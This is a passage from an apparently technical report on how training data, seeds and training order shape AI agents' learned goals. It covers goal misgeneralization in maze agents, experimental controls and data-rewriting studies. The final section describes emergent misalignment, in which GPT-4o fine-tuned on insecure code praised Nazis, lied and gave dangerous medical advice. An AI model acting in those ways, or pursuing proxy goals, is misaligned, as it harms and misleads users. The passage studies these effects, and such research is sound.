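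The 2% figure does not carry over to other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three mazes, each with an intended goal and a proxy, an unintended goal that usually calls for the same behaviour. In one maze, the intended goal was a piece of cheese and the proxy was the corner where the cheese usually lay. When levels were drawn at random, agents in this maze kept pursuing the proxy until the two goals called for different behaviour in about 10% of the levels. The threshold was also about 10% in a maze with keys and chests, but about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

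They also prove that a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose the total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of the levels distinguish the two goals. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can lose at most 1 in each of those levels, or 0.01 averaged over all levels. If training can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can produce this agent. The proof shows only that this could happen, but it makes underdetermination a matter of degree, since data can distinguish two goals in principle but too weakly to affect training.

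Choosing training levels by regret lowered the thresholds. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible reward minus the reward it got. Regret-based training keeps sending the agent back to levels where its estimated regret is high. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it is elsewhere, so it gets more practice with cheese elsewhere. In this maze, every regret-based method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of the generated levels separated the goals. But the methods need good estimates of regret. With keys and chests, one of them did worse than drawing levels at random when it had to estimate the best possible reward from past attempts.

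The level generator stayed the same in these comparisons, so the algorithm caused the change in preference. But it did so by changing which mazes the agent practised in, so the change still came through the agent's experience.

Another test on CoinRun showed that two parts of the same agent can learn different preferences from the same ambiguous training data. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, then kept moving right. Its critic, however, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. A visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

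### Equal scores, different seeds

Machine-learning researchers often call this problem underspecification, following D'Amour, Heller and colleagues' *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data.

One of their illustrations is an epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the first case counts determine only that difference. With invented numbers, β = 0.6 with D = 2 days and β = 0.2 with D = 10 days both give a growth rate of 0.1 a day, but infections peak at about 1.5% of the population under the first pair and about 15% under the second. An algorithm that fits the early counts will return one pair or the other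 depending on where its search starts.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks by retraining them with different seeds. Fifty image classifiers scored 75.9% on familiar images, give or take 0.11 points. The researchers then ran stress tests on such sets of models, using inputs that probe a particular disposition. In every application they studied, including medical imaging and language, they found that familiar data had not determined some important disposition.

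Retraining with new seeds can therefore help to diagnose a fault. If the data contain a misleading clue that the most accurate model has to use, every seed should produce the same fault. Faults that vary between seeds suggest that the data fit more than one preference. However, a fault that appears with every seed does not show that the data required it, because the network and algorithm can favour the same preference each time. Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour across several seeds in CoinRun, where the data fit more than one preference.

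Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined a case where the seed did matter. In the original experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the maze and trained more than 1,000 agents. Among 100 agents that differed only in their seed, most again preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the alternative was a green line, many chose the line and others chose the gem.

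The way a computer stores colour explains this. An image reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is full red plus full green. A yellow line therefore appears in both the red and green grids, and an agent can learn to find it with either. Against a black background, a green line is invisible in the red grid, so an agent that relies on that grid will go to the yellow gem. When offered a red line and a green line on black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for a little over half of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the gem to the red line.

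"Colour or shape" poorly described the choice the data had left open, because the agents were often choosing between red and green grids, an option the original experiment did not list. Of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. The seed in these experiments set both the starting weights and the mazes each agent practised in, so some of the variation may have come from the sample of mazes, even though the rule for generating them never changed.

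### What 298 maze agents preferred

These experiments mostly trained each agent on a single goal. Brown and Young, whose red-cross agent is this report's running example, trained many of their agents on one goal and then continued training the same weights on another. They asked whether a description of the training pipeline is enough to predict how the agent will resolve an ambiguity.

Each goal had one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). Brown and Young's first analysis covered 108 agents. The full collection of 298 included agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor object. All agents faced the same 276 pairs of test objects. Some of those objects were green, were circles or were hollow diamonds, and no agent had trained on any such object. Brown and Young used the pairwise scores described earlier to rank the objects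 for each agent. To measure how much an agent valued a feature such as red, they averaged over the objects that had it.

Shape outweighed colour on average, but the red-diamond agent strongly favoured red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

It is also the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem. The two studies used different networks and drew the objects differently, and either difference could explain the reversal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the original images for the agent had made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent could hardly have pursued the shape of a line when it could not see the line. Neither result supports a general rule about whether trained networks prefer colour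 or shape.

The agents with two training stages showed four further patterns:

- **Persistence.** An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly valued blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses.
- **Strengthening.** When both goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more than it would have if only the second goal had contained it.
- **Inhibition.** The feature that was new in the second goal gained less. An agent that already pursued red things and then trained on red crosses came to value crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on red crosses.
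- **Order effects.** When two goals shared a feature, swapping the stages often changed the final preferences. Without a shared feature, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

These findings come from data interventions. To measure persistence, for instance, Brown and Young compared pipelines that were identical except that the first goal had a different colour or shape in place of the feature in question. They averaged over many such comparisons, which matters because each pipeline had only one seed.

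Inhibition makes sense if an agent learns mainly when it is failing. An agent that already heads for red things will reach red crosses without learning about their shape. The training curves fit this account. Many agents earned less for a while after the goal changed, but some did not, because they were already pursuing a feature of the new goal. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". A rat that has learned to expect food after a light will learn little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

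### A model with ten numbers

Brown and Young then built a model, latent policy gradients, that simulates the formation of these preferences with ten adjustable numbers instead of the network's millions of weights. The numbers are latent variables, meaning that they are inferred from behaviour rather than read from the network. In the model, an agent gives an object the score

v = φ · Sw

where φ is a list of ten zeros and ones that marks the object's colour and shape, and w is the list of latent variables. S, the saliency matrix, sets how readily training changes the value of each feature. It also allows training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another, as sometimes happened with the real agents.

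If the goal is the only object in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability p = σ(v). Training then climbs the slope of

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The first term is the chance of earning the reward. The second, weighted by τ, is a bonus for acting unpredictably and is largest at p = 0.5. Without the bonus, v would grow forever, since p never reaches 1.

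To find where training stops, first take the slope of J with respect to p, which is 1 + τ ln((1 − p)/p). Because p = σ(v), the logarithm equals −v, so this slope is 1 − τv. Multiplying by the slope of p with respect to v, which is p(1 − p), and by the slope of v with respect to w gives

slope of J = (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

Here Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. Everything in front of Sᵀφ is a single number, so during one stage w can only move along a straight line in the direction of Sᵀφ. It stops when v reaches 1/τ, the target value. The end point is

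new w = old w + (1/τ − v) Sᵀφ / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

where v is the goal's score at the start of the stage and ‖Sᵀφ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Sᵀφ. In geometric terms, this is a projection. Many settings of w would give the goal its target value, and the rule moves to the one closest to where w already is. The data supply one equation, as in x + y = 2, and the starting point settles the rest.

### Red crosses, then black crosses

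The simplest case sets S to the identity matrix, so training changes all features equally readily and none affects another. An object's score is then its colour value plus its shape value, and each stage splits the goal's shortfall from the target equally between its two features. With a target of 2 and every value starting at 0, the rule gives:

| Training | Red | Cross | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
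| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

In the first stage, a red cross has a score of 0 and a shortfall of 2, so red and cross gain 1 each. When the goal changes to a black cross, its score is already 1 because of its shape. The shortfall is only 1, so cross and black gain 0.5 each.

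The table shows all four patterns. Red still has a value of 1 after the second stage, although an agent trained only on black crosses would give it 0 (persistence). The shared feature, cross, ends at 1.5 instead of 1 (strengthening). Black ends at 0.5, half of what it reaches in an agent with no earlier training (inhibition). Reversing the stages exchanges the values of red and black (an order effect).

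These differences would show up in behaviour. When the agent trained first on red crosses is offered a red ring and a black ring, its scores are 1 for the red ring, 0.5 for the black ring and 0 for reaching neither. By the softmax formula, it reaches the red ring first 51% of the time and the black ring first 31%. For the agent trained in the reverse order, these percentages are swapped.

Goals with nothing in common give a different result. After a red cross, a black ring scores 0, so black and ring gain 1 each while red and cross keep their values of 1. The reverse order gives the same final values, which matches the lack of strong order effects in the real agents.

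The identity matrix makes the values of cross and red equal, so it cannot explain why the red-cross agent preferred crosses to red things. A larger entry for cross can explain this preference. If the entry is 2 for cross and 1 for red, the same training gives cross a value of 1.6 and red a value of 0.4. In the matrix that Brown and Young fitted to all their agents, the strength of cross was 8.88, compared with 4.52 for red and 1.59 for black. Red was also stronger than diamond (3.50), which is consistent with the red-diamond agent's preference for red.

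After one stage of training on red crosses, a simulated agent that started with their fitted initial values is given a choice between a red ring and a black cross. It reaches the black cross first in 62% of runs, the red ring first in 8%, and neither in the remaining 30%.

### How well the model predicts

The full model has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young tested it on pipelines they had left out of the fitting. They also fitted it to agents with one training stage and used it to predict agents with two. The table gives the average loss, which is 0 for perfect predictions of how often an agent reaches each object or neither:

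| Model | Left-out pipelines | Two stages predicted from one |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same model, order ignored | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same model, last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for all outcomes | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The model does much better than guessing, and ignoring the earlier stage makes it clearly worse. This is good evidence that early training data still influence preferences after later training. The evidence that order matters is weaker, because ignoring order worsens performance on held-out pipelines by only 0.002, which is less than the standard error of about 0.003.

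The worked example shows how a model that ignores order can do so well. If an agent had to reach the target of 2 for red crosses and black crosses at the same time, the solution closest to zero would give red and black 0.67 each and cross 1.33. This solution still gives the first goal's colour some value and the shared shape the highest value. It misses only the difference between red and black. Order also has no meaning for pipelines with a single stage and little effect on goals without a shared feature, so an average over all pipelines understates its importance where it matters. Brown and Young also acknowledge that their model may not yet capture the real order effects properly.

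The experiments used one kind of network, one algorithm (PPO), one type of maze and at most two stages. The saliency matrix is fitted to this combination, and its numbers may be quite different for another. The model also scores each object by adding separate values for colour and shape, so it would not fit an agent that preferred red crosses but not red things or crosses in general.

Using one seed per pipeline is the most serious limit on claims about individual agents. Brown and Young reply that their many permutations of colours and shapes play a similar role to repeated seeds. This is a reasonable defence of the averages, because accidents of individual runs will tend to cancel out, but it does not support claims about one pipeline, such as the red-diamond agent's preference for red. Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed how much a single agent's preference can depend on its seed in a similar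 maze.

### Data, architecture and order as joint causes

The projection rule separates three causes. The goal's features, φ, come from the training data. The saliency matrix reflects the network, the learning algorithm, and how the objects were drawn. The old w comes from earlier stages, and so from earlier data.

The rule does not attribute a fixed share of a preference to each factor. In the worked example, a stage of training on black crosses raises the value of black by 1 in a new agent, by 0.5 in an agent already trained on red crosses, and by 0 in an agent already trained on black crosses. A different saliency matrix would change the first two numbers but not the third. The effect of training data measured on one model may therefore not predict its effect on another.

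Whether order counts as part of the data depends partly on how "dataset" is defined. An agent trained on red crosses and then black ones has trained on the same goals, for the same number of steps, as an agent trained in the reverse order. If a dataset is an unordered collection, agents can learn different preferences from the same dataset, contrary to Betker's claim that the dataset determines the model. If a dataset is a sequence, order is another feature of the data that a developer can choose.

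A defender of Betker could answer that three million steps per stage are too few. Brown and Young mention research suggesting that much longer training might weaken the influence of salient features and early goals. It would not do so in their model, because the slope is zero once a goal reaches its target value, and further training on the same mazes changes nothing.

Different mazes would distinguish between the preferences. Suppose that the developer adds an unrewarded red ring to each maze with the red cross. Heading for red things no longer earns the full reward, so the data now provide something like a second equation. In the model with an identity matrix and a zero start, the agent is at first equally likely to reach the cross, the ring or neither. The first update raises the value of cross by twice as much as that of red and lowers the value of ring. Brown and Young's results with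 real agents give some support to this account. When they fitted the model only to pipelines without distractors, its loss on pipelines with distractors was 0.154, compared with 0.366 for predicting equal chances.

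## Experiments that change the training data and retrain

Adding an unrewarded red ring to the red-cross mazes is one way to find out whether a preference changes with the training data. Experimenters have several others, and each answers a different question:

| Design | The change | The question |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Take out some of the data | Did the preference depend on them, given the rest of the dataset? |
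| Addition | Put in new data | Are they enough to produce the preference? |
| Relabelling | Change the rewards or answers, but keep the situations and actions | Did the labels matter, or only the recorded behaviour? |
| Rewriting | Change one detail inside the examples | Which property of the examples matters? |
| Swapping | Train two models on each other's datasets | Does the preference follow the model or the data? |
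| Varying the dose | Use several amounts of the same data | How much does it take, and is there a threshold? |

Some experiments from earlier sections are of these types. Li and colleagues relabelled their logs by negating the rewards, and Langosco and colleagues varied the dose by changing the share of levels with a randomly placed coin.

The effect of removing data is easy to misread, because the remaining data can make up for what is missing. Suppose three drivers each provide ten recordings at a junction. Anna and Ben each go left nine times, and Carla goes left twice. An imitator that copies their frequencies goes left 67% of the time. If it is retrained without either Anna's or Ben's recordings, it goes left 55% of the time. An experimenter who removed one driver at a time would find two drops of 12 points and conclude that the agent prefers left regardless of whose recordings it learns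 from. Removing both Anna's and Ben's recordings lowers the rate by 47 points, to 20%, and reverses the preference.

Experiments that add training data have a different weakness. Adding a thousand recordings of right turns would make almost any imitator prefer right, but that does not show why an existing agent prefers right.

### Controls

An experimenter who deletes 500 left turns also needs a second arm (a group of training runs under one condition) with 500 examples deleted at random. If the preference for left falls by 20 points in the first arm and by 15 in the second, most of the fall is not specific to deleting left turns. A new random sample for each seed is best, since any single sample might happen to contain something important.

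When the experimenter adds data, the equivalent control is to add irrelevant data that match the new data in length, style and position in training. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, show why this matters. They trained 32 small language models from scratch, eight in each of four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a single training step. The new row contained a short passage about a person who appears in the training text, a similar passage about an invented person, or random characters. The remaining eight models trained on the original row. Models with the same seed had identical weights until that step. The two prose passages changed the update by almost the same amount.

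Fifty steps later, the models trained on one prose passage predicted it better than the models trained on the other, for both passages and all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the difference. They would have reached the wrong conclusion if they had compared each model only with its unaltered twin, because the largest difference from the twin at the end of training was on a passage the model had never been trained on. Any change to the row slightly changed the rest of training. Comparing two altered models with each other removed this shared effect.

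The tests also need to be new to every arm. If only one arm trained in the maze used for testing, the result may reflect memory of that maze rather than a preference between objects. Unseen tests are easy to arrange for maze agents but harder for language models, as the leaked mathematics problems showed.

### Seeds and test episodes

Suppose an experimenter trains ten agents on each of two datasets, with a different seed for each agent. The agents in one arm choose the cross 80% of the time on average and those in the other 65%. In both arms, the standard deviation across seeds is 10 points. The standard error of the difference is

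√(10²/10 + 10²/10) = 4.5 points

and the 95% margin of error is about twice that. The difference is therefore 15 points, give or take about 9, which is good evidence that the dataset matters but leaves open whether the effect is 6 points or 24.

With one seed per arm, the standard error of the difference is √(10² + 10²), or 14 points. Two agents would differ by 15 points or more 29% of the time even if the datasets had identical effects. If the true effect were 15 points, comparing a single pair of agents would give the wrong direction about one time in seven. The experimenter could not tell how unreliable the result was, because a single seed per arm gives no estimate of the spread across seeds.

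Running the trained agents through more mazes does not solve this problem. The variance of an agent's measured share has two parts:

variance between seeds + p(1 − p)/k

where p is the agent's true share and k is the number of rollouts. With p = 0.8 and 100 rollouts, the second part has a standard deviation of 4 points. It contributes 16 of the 100 squared points of variance in the first arm, and about 23 in the second. If the experimenter ran infinitely many rollouts, the margin of error would fall from about 9 points to about 8. Doubling the number of seeds would reduce it to about 6. A million rollouts of one agent measure that agent's preference very precisely, but they provide no information about how the next seed would turn out.

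Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated these sources of noise in real agents. The experiment compared networks with and without memory in a small grid world, using 30 seeds for each, and tested every trained agent three more times. Detecting a true 5-point gap in success rate 80% of the time would require 43 seeds with one round of testing, and still 36 with three. The figures may differ when comparing datasets instead of architectures, but the reasoning is the same.

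Extra testing helped much more with a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task. About three quarters of the variation in that verdict was noise from the tests, and new tests reversed it for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Detecting a 10-point difference took 93 seeds with one round of testing and 46 with three. Counting how many agents "prefer the cross" could be just as wasteful, so analysing each agent's share of choices is usually better. Conclusions about mazes outside the test set also need more test mazes. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, estimating the gap to within 5 points took 21 seeds for a fixed set of mazes but 178 for mazes in general.

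*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports that splitting ten runs of one algorithm, which differed only in their seeds, into two groups of five produced a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0016). *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to calculate in advance the number of seeds an experiment needs. For the invented experiment, a standard formula gives about 7 seeds per arm to detect a 15-point gap 80% of the time, and about 63 to detect a 5-point gap equally often.

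Using the same seeds in both arms can reduce the number of training runs needed. If agents with the same seed tend to score high or low together, with a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error in the example falls from about 9 points to about 6. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) states that pairing helps only if the correlation is positive, which isn't guaranteed. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, models with the same seed were identical for the first 199 steps, but their correlation on the main measure was close to zero.

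Experiments that vary the amount of training data especially need several seeds, because a chance result at one amount can look like a threshold. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained several kinds of robot policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations, four SmolVLA policies trained with different seeds succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of 10 episodes. They differed mainly in how often the arm failed to start moving (8, 7, 4 and 0 times, respectively). The seed seems to have determined how strongly each policy learned to imitate the pause at the start of the recordings. Depending on the seed, a researcher who trained only one of these policies might have concluded that 200 demonstrations were plenty or that they were nearly useless.

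### Rewriting the text a model learned from

Retraining a large language model from scratch for each question costs too much for most researchers. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, propose repeating only a short stretch of pretraining. Their recipe needs a model whose developers have published the training text in its original order and saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. It has four steps:

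1. **Choose documents.** Pick test questions on which the model shows the behaviour at some checkpoint. Then search the text it read just before that checkpoint for documents that might be responsible.
2. **Alter them.** Replace the documents or edit them, depending on the hypothesis.
3. **Retrain.** Go back to the checkpoint before that stretch of text. Restore the optimizer's state as well, since it affects the size of the next updates, and train on the altered text in the original order.
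4. **Compare.** Test the new checkpoint against one that repeated the same stretch with the original text.

In one case study, Nadkarni and colleagues applied this to two OLMo 2 models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights, using SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions. They picked questions that the model had just learned to answer. For each question, they used BM25, a keyword search method, to find the 1,000 most relevant documents in the preceding stretch. They replaced these with irrelevant documents, nearly always of exactly the same length. This changed 15% of the documents for the smaller model and 21% for the larger one.

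They also tried the opposite. They took questions that the model learned only at the next checkpoint and moved the relevant documents forward, so that the model read them earlier. The table gives average accuracy over three runs:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions just learned** | | |
| Original text repeated | 89.8% | 80.6% |
| Relevant documents removed | 48.3% | 50.6% |
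| **Questions not yet learned** | | |
| Original text repeated | 20.4% | 11.9% |
| Relevant documents added | 47.1% | 59.4% |

Repeating the training on the original text was an essential control. Nadkarni and colleagues had selected the "just learned" questions because the original checkpoints answered them all correctly, but when they repeated the training on the same text, the larger model got only 80.6% right. Some of its earlier correct answers had been luck, and even identical runs gave different results, which the researchers attribute to the way training is divided among many processors. The larger model scored 49 points lower after training on the altered text than at the original checkpoint, but the missing documents accounted for only 30 of those points.

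Without the relevant documents, accuracy was still about twice the 25% that came from always giving the most common answer. The model may have learned the rest from earlier text or from documents that the search missed. The search also found many only loosely related documents. In a sample that GPT-5 judged, 10% to 61% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the search method.

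Removing the documents found by a second search method, which compares meanings rather than keywords, lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 30.4 points, compared with 41.5 for keyword search. Nadkarni and colleagues take this as a sign that keyword search finds more relevant documents, and GPT-5's judgements support this. But the keyword run also replaced 19% of the text, while the other run replaced 10%, so part of its larger effect may come from the amount removed. Replacing 19% of the text at random would help to separate the effect of relevance from the effect of amount.

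Another case study, on simple facts such as the capital of France, had better controls. Replacing documents that mentioned both "France" and "Paris" reduced accuracy on the chosen facts but hardly changed it on other facts. The results were similar whether the replacements were unrelated or described the same kind of fact about other places, so the effect came from losing mentions of that particular pair. Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the model from learning the facts at all, but this meant replacing between 17% and 44% of the documents.

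The case study closest to an action preference tested which profession a model took "she" to refer to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". Nadkarni and colleagues picked sentences on which the model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't. They then swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions. To target the smaller model's bias towards men, they altered 12% of the documents but only 0.6% of the text. The swap reduced bias towards men and bias towards women in both models, although the larger model's results rest on only 29 pairs of sentences for one direction and 18 for the other.

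This is stronger evidence about a specific feature of the data than removing whole documents would be, because so little of each document changed. But the model was early in pretraining and was tested immediately after training on the altered text. The effect of the single passage in Speck and Shepard's experiment had faded by the end of training. The effects of changing thousands of documents may last longer, but training in the case studies stopped too early to tell.

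### Exchanging datasets between models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping the fine-tuning data between models. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example instructions and responses, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used three seeds for each pairing, which gave twelve models.

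They tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice that psychologists have described in people. In a test for anchoring, for example, the model decides what share of some equipment to allocate to a project. In one version, the question first mentions an irrelevant figure of 74%. If the model chooses a higher share in that version than in the one without the figure, it gets a positive score. Scores range from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the irrelevant detail made no difference on average.

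Each model's 32 scores form a list, and the distance between two lists shows how much the models' biases differ. To find out whether the models resembled each other more by pretraining or by fine-tuning, Itzhak and colleagues grouped them each way and calculated the silhouette score. For a model with an average distance a to the others in its group and b to those in the other group, the score is

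(b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all models is close to 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap. The researchers repeated the analysis with separate scores for each of the 200 scenarios used to test a bias:

| Models grouped by | One score per bias | Scores per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Clustering algorithm, without labels | 0.104 | 0.052 |
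| Random assignment | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Models that shared pretraining had more similar bias scores than models that shared fine-tuning data. Grouping the models by pretraining separated their scores as well as or better than grouping them with an algorithm that looked for two clusters in the scores. But the pretraining groups overlapped heavily. With one score per bias, two models with the same pretraining were on average only about 11% closer than two with different pretraining. For fine-tuning data, the figure was about 4%.

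Individual biases differ greatly from this average. One test measured whether the model judged valid arguments by how believable their conclusions were. OLMo scored −0.20 after fine-tuning on Tulu-2 and −0.23 after Flan, while T5 scored 0.08 and 0.10, so the score varied with the pretrained model and hardly at all with the fine-tuning data. For the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one owns, OLMo scored −0.55 after Tulu-2 and −0.15 after Flan. The scores from the three seeds for one dataset did not overlap with those for the other, so the fine-tuning data clearly affected this bias.

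#### Assumptions behind the causal graph

Itzhak and colleagues interpret their results with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In their graph, pretraining shapes a hidden tendency inside the model, called latent bias, which influences the observed scores. Fine-tuning data may affect either the latent bias or the scores, while the random seed affects only the scores.

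The experiment cannot test that last assumption, because nobody measured the latent bias. The observed scores do vary. On a test of preference for the status quo, the three OLMo models fine-tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. The researchers treat scores within 0.088 of zero as neutral, but they derived that threshold from the number of test questions, so it doesn't account for chance variation in training. They argue that averaging over seeds recovers a stable pattern, since the averages correlate with the scores of the original fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, but even the higher correlation leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

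The arrow from pretraining also combines several causes, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text. The exchange changed the fine-tuning data on its own, but it changed the starting weights and the architecture together. The experiment therefore supports a claim about the pretrained model, not specifically about its data. Isolating the effect of the data would require pretraining one architecture on two bodies of text, which the researchers rule out as too expensive.

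The comparison may also have understated the effect of fine-tuning, because weaker fine-tuning leaves more of the pretrained model's behaviour in place. To save computation, the researchers used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The original T5 model fine-tuned on Flan scored 0.50 on the test with valid arguments, but the three new versions scored only about 0.10.

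The best answer to this objection comes from six models that other groups had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral without LoRA. Models were again more similar when they shared pretraining (0.096) than when they shared fine-tuning data (0.014). However, both experiments compare only two pretrained models, and running more seeds doesn't increase that number. The results are good evidence that these starting points mattered more than these datasets for written choices, but showing that pretraining usually matters more would require many more pairs of pretrained models.

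### Replaying a training log exactly

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, logged everything a simulated car learned from and replayed the log with parts left out, so that the car's choices during the replay could not affect its later data. The car's policy was a table instead of a neural network. For each situation, the table listed an estimated value for each of nine combinations of steering and pedals, and the car chose the combination with the highest value. Each log entry recorded one update to the table.

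The researchers labelled an update as a bad experience if it involved a collision, leaving the road or a lesser hazard. They replayed the log three times from the same starting table. The first replay kept every update and reproduced the trained agent exactly. The second skipped the bad experiences. The third kept them but removed their penalties, which is a form of relabelling.

A simplified update shows the difference. Suppose that driving straight has an estimated value of 40, and that the car then leaves the road, which ends the episode and costs 100. Each update moves the estimate a fraction of the way towards the result, here one tenth:

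- With the full update, the value becomes 40 + 0.1 × (−100 − 40) = 26.
- Without the penalty, it becomes 40 + 0.1 × (0 − 40) = 36, because the car still loses whatever reward it would have earned later.
- Without the update, it stays at 40.

If braking has a value of 38, the car goes straight only when the replay skips the update.

Irfan and colleagues trained the car in six stages of increasing difficulty and tested each version of the table from 40 starting positions. In three stages, the versions differed by at most two successes. The table gives the number of times the car reached its goal in the others:

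| Stage | Full log | Bad experiences skipped | Only penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop of road | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties from bad experiences did more harm than removing the experiences entirely. Irfan and colleagues suggest that a dangerous action without its penalty still earns the ordinary reward for making progress, so the car may learn to prefer it.

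The result for the full task is less clear than it looks. The bad experiences made up 22% of the updates in that stage, and the study has no replay that removes 22% of the ordinary updates at random. Many of the car's decisions were also close to ties, so editing tens of thousands of updates might have changed those decisions regardless of what the updates contained.

The researchers also looked for the causes of single decisions. They examined 47 situations that arose shortly before an altered version of the agent failed, and in which the original agent would have acted differently. In 46 of them, removing a small group of bad experiences, or in some cases only their penalties, made the original agent choose the same action as the version that failed. For 25 decisions, a single experience was enough. Removing equally many bad experiences from elsewhere never changed the choice, but this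 is a weak control because most entries in the agent's table don't influence one another. A better control, removing ordinary experiences of the alternative action in the same situation, changed the choice in 6 of the 26 cases where such experiences existed.

In one situation, the agent preferred steering left and braking over going straight and accelerating, by a margin of 6.14. The replay traced this preference to episode 435, in which going straight had taken the car off the road. Without the update from that episode, the agent would have preferred to go straight by 1.49. With the update but not its penalty, it would still have preferred left, by 0.48. The experience itself moved the margin by 1.97, and the penalty by another 5.66.

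The replay involves no randomness, so the differences are exact without averaging, which is rare in research on training data. Each replay also takes far less computation than new training. The results can serve as a standard for checking methods that only estimate the effect of removing data, but they are exact only for one log and one agent. Irfan and colleagues trained each stage once, so another seed might have produced a different log and different causes. A neural network would be harder to analyse this way, because each update changes weights that affect many situations.

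The replay also leaves out how the agent would have responded to the change. Without episode 435, a car that was still learning would rate going straight highest in that situation, so it would probably try it again. If it left the road again, it would receive the penalty and learn from that later episode to prefer left. Replay measures what episode 435 contributed to this agent's final values. Finding out whether agents trained without that episode would behave differently requires new training runs with fresh exploration.

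## How training on one kind of action changes choices of another kind

After going off the road, the car in the replayed log learned to steer differently in the same situation. Training data can also change choices that seem unrelated to them. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on answers to 6,000 programming tasks. The answers contained code that an attacker could exploit, and they did not warn the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to harmful answers elsewhere "emergent misalignment".

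### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues had another language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original misalignment rates as 20% on eight questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, because Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions after seeing which produced interesting answers.

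They also trained models on two control datasets:

| Dataset | Request | Response | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary programming task | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | The same task | Secure code | No |
| Teaching | Asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | Insecure code | No |

The insecure and secure datasets have the same requests, so their different effects must come from the responses. But the recorded actions alone cannot be the cause, because the teaching dataset has the same responses as the insecure one. The effect depended on how the action related to the situation, namely that the responses contained insecure code nobody had asked for. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching requests provide an innocent explanation for the insecure code. The model may instead have tied what it learned to the extra wording in those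 requests. Adding an equally long but irrelevant note to the ordinary requests would help to distinguish these explanations.

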